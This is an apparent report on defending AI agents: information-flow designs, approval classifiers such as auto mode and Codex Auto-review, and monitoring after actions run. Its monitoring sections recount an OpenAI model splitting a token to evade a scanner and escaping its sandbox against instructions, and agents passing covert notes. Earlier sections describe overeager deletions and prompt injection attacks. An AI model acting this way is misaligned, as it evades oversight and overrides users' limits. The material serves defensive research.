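Some rules cannot be enforced by any engine of this kind, however good its snapshot. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions. The mechanism must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation, because the run might end before that step. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each one in effect bans some definite bad event.

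A monitor needs only two states to enforce the rule "Send no message after reading a file." It starts in the first state, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it halts the program if it tries to send a message. The shop's rule that no refund above $100 may go out without an approval works the same way.

A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a service forever. For the shop, such a rule might be "every customer whose parcel is lost eventually gets a refund". However long a customer has waited, the refund could still come tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. A deadline of 14 days would turn the rule into a safety property. But halting the agent on the last day wouldn't pay the customer, and Schneider notes that some safety properties remain unenforceable.

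Information flow is the more awkward case for agents. Suppose a company wants an agent's public messages to reveal nothing about a secret file. Whether a message reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a monitor that watches one run can't determine that. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies there is no leak. For example, the ban on sending after reading stops the leak, but it also stops every harmless message the agent would have sent after opening a file, so some false alarms are inherent in using a monitor to enforce this kind of rule.

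### Tracking where data came from

A less drastic alternative is to track each piece of data and restrict only the actions that depend on it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this with two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The first model receives only the request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague. The second model writes the summary but has no tools. Instructions hidden in the notes by an attacker may distort the summary, but they can't add another email to the program, because it was written before the notes were read.

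The interpreter also records where every value came from and checks each tool call against the company's policies before running it. A policy can forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. These checks matter because an attacker who can't add a step could still corrupt the data used in an existing one.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo in its original tests, with comparable performance on the tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel systems, and 35 attack goals that an attacker plants in the data. The most recent figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's designers. They split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of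 five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it.

The models behind this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5, so the newest models had little to gain from CaMeL on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, because in a large exercise, attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection against added steps comes from its structure, so it shouldn't weaken when attackers find better wording.

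The protection did fail when agents passed data to each other. In a demonstration, an attacker planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database and a coordinating agent had the result summarised, and neither was hijacked. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to the attacker. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. With that change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, though the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%.

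On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for multiple agents, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. One reason for the lower success rate is that the first model has to write its program before it has seen any results. The tests already included descriptions of what each tool returns, because the agents did poorly without them. CaMeL also ran with no data policies, so these figures don't include the drawbacks or benefits of those policies.

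Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent more freedom. It labels every piece of data to show whether the source is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES normally hides untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. The model can choose to read the text, but FIDES then refuses any consequential action the model proposes based on it.

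FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo with its rules on, but practical attacks got through with them off, so the protection came from the checks and not only from hiding text. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES blocks direct copying of secret data, but someone who can observe the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer something from it. We would expect this kind of leak from Schneider's result.

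### Lost tasks and saved approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs like CaMeL and FIDES can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a task as lost whenever the rules block an action, but lets the unprotected agent finish without interruption. In practice, a company would make the unprotected agent ask a person before any consequential action, while a protected agent needs to ask only when a proposed action fails the rules.

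Measured this way, even a basic version of label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then built an agent that considers the rules when it plans, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Part of the reduction comes from asking users to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten things to do, a user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. However, a user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction has approved every action that follows from it. The experiment assumed harmless conditions and a person who approves correctly, so it measured how much work users were spared but not the mistakes they would make.

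A more basic problem for the shop is that these designs generally treat the user as trusted and outside data as suspect. The shop's user is the customer, who gains from a false claim, so the shop would have to label the customer's messages as untrusted and trust only its own instructions and records. FIDES can let an isolated model extract a yes or no from untrusted text, and a policy may accept the answer because it carries so little information. This is sensible protection against hidden instructions, but a dishonest customer needs only a false "yes" to "was the parcel lost?" to get a refund.

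### Permissions written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls but not data flows. Its rules allow or forbid a call depending on the arguments. For the shop, a rule could permit the refund tool only for one order number and only up to $100. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. It then returns the reason to the agent, which can try another way to finish the task.

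Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because an attacker might influence those proposals, Progent passes each one to a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another doesn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but someone has to approve any that add permissions. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

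Progent, tested with GPT-4o, reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop those.

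| Design and test | Successful attacks, before and after | Cost in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in every agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% → 0.2%, AgentDojo split among agents | 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | None succeeded with rules on, AgentDojo | Up to 30% on AgentDojo for designs of this type |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0%, AgentDojo | Little or none reported |
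| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | 70.3% → 3.9%, ASB | Little or none reported |

Progent appears to offer the best trade-off in this table, although the rows use different models and different versions of the tests. In its main runs, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system approve every request for more permissions. The solver's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval therefore offered no protection, and the low attack rates came from the narrow rules the language model drafted. The first draft of the rules, with no later changes, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a security-minded person reviewed the rules and every expansion of permissions.

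*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete policies, and warns that a malicious tool result could lead it to loosen its own rules. The solver addresses the second criticism as long as somebody refuses the bad requests, but the first still applies. In the ASB results, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, so the model that drafted the rules allowed those tools.

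No permission list can stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task itself needs, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. If a customer falsely claims that a $60 parcel never arrived, every rule in the shop's policy allows the refund, because the tool and order number are correct and the amount is below the limit.

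## Do people or AI classifiers catch more harmful actions before they run?

A fixed rule can't determine whether a request to "clean up old branches" includes a colleague's branches, so cases like this need judgement. Coding agents at first left that judgement to the user, who had to approve each risky action, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving the job to a second AI model. This model does far better than the typical user in the companies' own tests, but its results in independent tests are much less favourable.

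### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed tool call and holds it until the user allows or refuses it. Users know better than any program what they wanted, but a developer may get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for routine commands, and many people start clicking "approve" without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval.

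These percentages don't prove that people have stopped checking what they approve. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful command and rejects nothing else will approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring to build a feature another way.

Many users let coding agents run some or all commands without asking for approval. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python script, which in practice allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI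 staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that begins with the word "python".

Experienced users keep some control. In Anthropic's usage data, they let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They monitor the run as a whole instead of checking each step. This requires them to notice when the agent strays from its task, which gets harder as its commands grow longer and as people run several agents at once.

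### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks tool calls. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans on 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that a project's own settings file can't turn it on, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't give a developer a more permissive mode.

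The classifier doesn't review everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Claude Code sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows all Python scripts, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
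2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reason is that developers can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier follows written instructions with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings or interfering with other people's jobs, along with a few exceptions. The instructions also cover how to interpret the user's wishes. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" shouldn't authorise a mass deletion.

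The model decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step before it answers. Only the second answer can block the call.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and instructions that an attacker planted in a web page never reach the classifier. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the removed text. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly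 asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the user's job or guessed, because the lookup result is among the text that Anthropic removed. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted instructions.

When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt, when it might otherwise end the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops.

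### The first figures

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked Claude Code to clean up a small folder containing temporary files, project notes and an old file of passwords for a live system. Claude Code deleted everything, including the only copy of the passwords.

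In March 2026 Anthropic published results for 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls and 10 of them are harmful overeager actions. The classifier's first stage flags about 850 harmless calls and 9 harmful ones. The second stage releases about 810 of the harmless calls and one of the harmful ones. The classifier therefore blocks about 8 of the 10 harmful calls and about 40 harmless ones. About five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though only 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked.

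The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Its engineers also used these actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases.

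In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

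Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully. In March, it was still unclear whether the second group was large enough to matter.

### The study with 1,053 testers

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt didn't run the dangerous command.

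The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and missed only six of those the testers caught. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap this wide. It is less clear whether the testers behaved like ordinary users and whether the comparison was fair. Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and used it to justify a new default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. Some may have noticed the command and reasonably decided that it couldn't hurt anyone in a test environment, or just wanted to finish the job. All of this would lower the human score. The score could also be too high, because people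 who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't.

The study also gives no false alarm rate for either people or the classifier. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, but it is for an earlier version of the classifier.

The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The early figure is arguably more worrying, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning of a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought the habit from their normal work, or they may not have understood what the command would do. Showing people fewer prompts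 would fix only part of the problem.

To match the classifier on these commands, developers working on their own projects would have to catch six or seven times as many as the testers did, which seems unlikely for routine prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

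### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

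These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often each kind of session gets flagged. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then have a slightly lower rate of serious harm.

Users also choose their mode and may pick manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review actions better than the classifier does. The comparison shows that manual approval lets serious harm through, but not which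 method lets more through.

False alarms alone could explain why about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, a figure Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 reviewed calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

The work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, is better evidence that the classifier has improved. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version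 had caught.

Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the rate on the unseen set alone may be a little higher. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic didn't publish a new false alarm rate, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

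Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models. None of the 2,160 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But with the classifier and all prompts switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. Zero successes in 2,160 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.14%, so the test can't establish that the classifier helped. It is evidence of how well the models themselves resist these attacks.

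The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, the Auto-review mode in Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, so the mode seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

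### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

Codex's Auto-review, released in April 2026, reviews only actions that would cross a system boundary. By default, Codex may read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. A second agent reviews any request to go beyond these limits and approves or refuses it based on the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

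Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1%. If the users were right to approve them all, its false alarm rate was 0.9%. But OpenAI built the product partly because users often approve commands they don't understand, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of these requests.

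The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the refusal rate for prompt injections dropped to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

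OpenAI warns in its documentation that the reviewer only evaluates requests to cross a boundary. If Codex deletes the wrong file in its own working folder, the reviewer doesn't check the deletion. Auto mode has a similar gap for file edits inside the project.

### When the request doesn't settle what is allowed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most critical independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for common maintenance jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and whether they concerned a live system. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system that also contained jobs with very similar names that the agent had to leave alone. For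 each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change.

Claude Code ran the requests in auto mode in a simulated environment and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the permitted items. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
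|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it didn't review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Part of the explanation is that edits inside the project are not sent to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it made such an edit, opening the project file that listed them and removing the entries. The agent was using the tool that was available, not trying to avoid review.

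The simulation probably exaggerates this problem. It kept the state of its simulated cloud services in files in the project folder, so an edit to one of those files counted as a deletion. On a real cloud service, editing a local record wouldn't delete anything from the provider's servers. However, some real projects do contain files that control live systems. Ji and colleagues give infrastructure configuration and data pipelines as examples. In such a project, being able to reverse an edit later helps little if another program acts on it first.

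The exemption explains only part of the result. Excluding file edits, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones. For branches, the agent worked entirely through commands that the classifier reviewed, and the classifier still allowed 17 of 22 harmful actions. Anthropic lists deleting too many branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode should block.

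Most of the gap therefore comes from unclear authorisation. To tell the user's jobs from a colleague's, the classifier would need a list of jobs and their owners, but that list arrives as a tool result, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. The classifier seems to judge commands by how dramatic they look instead. It missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the request was broad, although Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains some of this difference. On live systems it blocked a larger share of harmful actions, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

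The overall benefit was small. The same model safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with all checks off. Each task ran only once, so the difference could be luck.

The 81% and 17% miss rates are compatible because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from accidents that somebody noticed in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, before the improvements that followed Apollo's work. Anthropic has since begun to show the classifier the state of a repository before commands that could discard unsaved work, which supplies some of the missing information for code but not for cluster jobs or stored files. A company whose staff often give agents brief instructions about shared systems should expect a miss rate well above 17%, though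 probably below 81%.

Explicit requests create the opposite problem. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came from the user. Following the user's instructions is usually right, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise the user had pasted in an attacker's instructions. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The new category should help against a similar attack, provided the classifier recognises the transfer as a leak.

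### When the command doesn't show what it will do

Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper secretly sends out the user's data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version that differs only in the code inside the tool. The request and the command are the same, so a reviewer who reads only those cannot tell the two versions apart.

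With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, in which the danger was often easier to see, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's classifier, so these results don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The runs with and without auto mode also appear to have used different agent software, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

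Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that reviews what a command does. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and which connections it attempted. An AI model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one task, a command that should have updated a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

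When Caper replaced the normal classifier inside Claude Code, using the same models, it reduced harm on the tasks with hidden dangers from 62.7% to 6.9% and blocked 2% of the harmless twins. In a further test outside Claude Code, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had the full conversation but no report of effects. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. Without better information, a stricter classifier can therefore reduce its misses only by blocking a lot of harmless work.

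Running the command first might miss a malicious tool that detects the test environment and does nothing harmful until later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in this way. The method also works only for effects that the system can undo. A trial run can show that a script deletes a folder, but the online shop can't send a customer $900 as a test and then take it back.

### Which approvals to keep

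These studies show that a classifier catches more clearly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit. None of them tested careful reviewers who have time, know the system and see only a few important requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers also leave other decisions to people. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

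The shop's rule for refunds above $100 could work in the same way. The manager sees only a few requests a day and has time to check each one. Auto mode treats the user's words as permission, which would be a mistake here because the user is the customer. The shop also shouldn't lower the limit to $10 for extra safety. The manager would then have to review nearly every refund, and might soon approve the $900 ones without checking them.

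## What can monitoring do once an action has executed?

A check that runs before a refund can use only the information available at that moment. Suppose ten customers each report a lost $90 parcel in the same week, and all ten parcels were going to one house. Each claim looks ordinary when it arrives, and each refund is below the shop's $100 limit. Someone who reads the week's records together can notice the shared address. If the shop relies on monitoring, it can't stop the first bad refund, but it can find patterns across refunds.

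### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest form of monitoring is an event log, a record of what the agent did. For each refund, the shop's log might hold the time, the arguments, the credential and the payment service's reply. A check on the call can't use the reply because it runs before the payment service replies. A log also lets people ask questions nobody thought of when the agent ran. Once the shop knows about the house, it can search last year's refunds for the same address.

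A program can also scan the log and raise an alert when activity looks unusual, for example when an agent that normally issues five refunds an hour issues thirty. Another option is a trap that no legitimate task would touch. After staff posted the prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise in an internal chat, Anthropic added a canary string (a distinctive piece of text) there so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up. Traps like this should cause few false alarms, but they catch only the agents that touch them.

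Reviewing a whole sequence of actions can reveal a purpose that no single step shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access token, a kind of credential, and blocked the model's first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never found a complete token. Checking each command separately would have turned up nothing wrong, but the full sequence was clearly an attempt to get around the scanner.

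Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In the token case, the model wrote explicitly that it was avoiding the scanner. Reasoning can also show what the actions don't, such as whether an agent that cancels job abc123 looked up the owner or guessed. But an agent could use its explanations to persuade the monitor that a bad action is acceptable, which is why Anthropic withholds them from auto mode's classifier.

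### The case for watching instead of blocking

Monitoring runs alongside the agent, so harmless actions don't have to wait for a decision. If the monitor only raises alerts, a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. A company can therefore look for much vaguer signs of trouble than those that would justify blocking an action.

Monitoring can also cover several agents at once. According to OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its own agents in July 2026, two months before the break-in an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board. They did this with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A check on a single agent's call would have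 found a permitted write to a permitted service, but comparing the agents' records could have revealed that they were communicating.

The third argument is that monitoring can find harms for which nobody wrote a rule. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the break-in, it found an agent that had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice website. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Few people would think to write a rule about timestamps, but someone reading the whole run can tell that something has gone wrong. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on, which it could not have learned from any single run. However, it made these discoveries in hindsight, when it already knew roughly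 what to look for.

### OpenAI's paused model

The model that split the token was an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to it, and problems soon appeared. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for participants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

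OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a security boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

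To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor. It published no numbers, and its severity grades seem lenient given the examples. In one miss, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to log in to computing environments that belonged to other employees. The test is also weak evidence of how well the safeguards catch new kinds of misbehaviour, since OpenAI chose tasks where it already knew what had gone wrong.

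OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It published that report on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents had been running in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI hadn't yet deployed its current monitoring. The good record therefore applies only to activity that the monitor covered.

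### How much activity the monitors cover

After the break-in, OpenAI greatly expanded what it monitors. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI released in September, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

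Agents produce too much activity for humans to monitor realistically without more AI, according to a researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's system therefore works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

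Monitoring in stages saves money, but the investigators never examine what the detectors miss. If the detectors pass on 90% of harmful runs and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81%. OpenAI's August post doesn't give a miss rate or the number of alerts or false alarms. Alerts also take staff time to handle. A company that monitors 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags 1% of them gets 100 false alerts. At half an hour each, they take 50 hours a day.

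Anthropic monitors all of some types of traffic but samples only 0.02% of others, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's reading of the company's own report. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended its monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents.

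Monitoring can also cover less than its operator says it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used those platforms in that time. These classifiers block requests and don't monitor agents, but a monitor could also be off without anyone noticing, because a lack of alerts can mean either that it found nothing wrong or that it has stopped running. To catch such failures, OpenAI plans to run regular automated tests of whether its controls still work.

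### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the shop's agent starts issuing a wrong $90 refund every two minutes. Each refund is within the limit, so nothing blocks it. The shop loses an average of $45 a minute until the refunds stop.

| Time until the refunds stop | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 | $1,350 |
| 1 hour | 30 | $2,700 |
| 1 day | 720 | $64,800 |
| 12 days | 8,640 | $777,600 |

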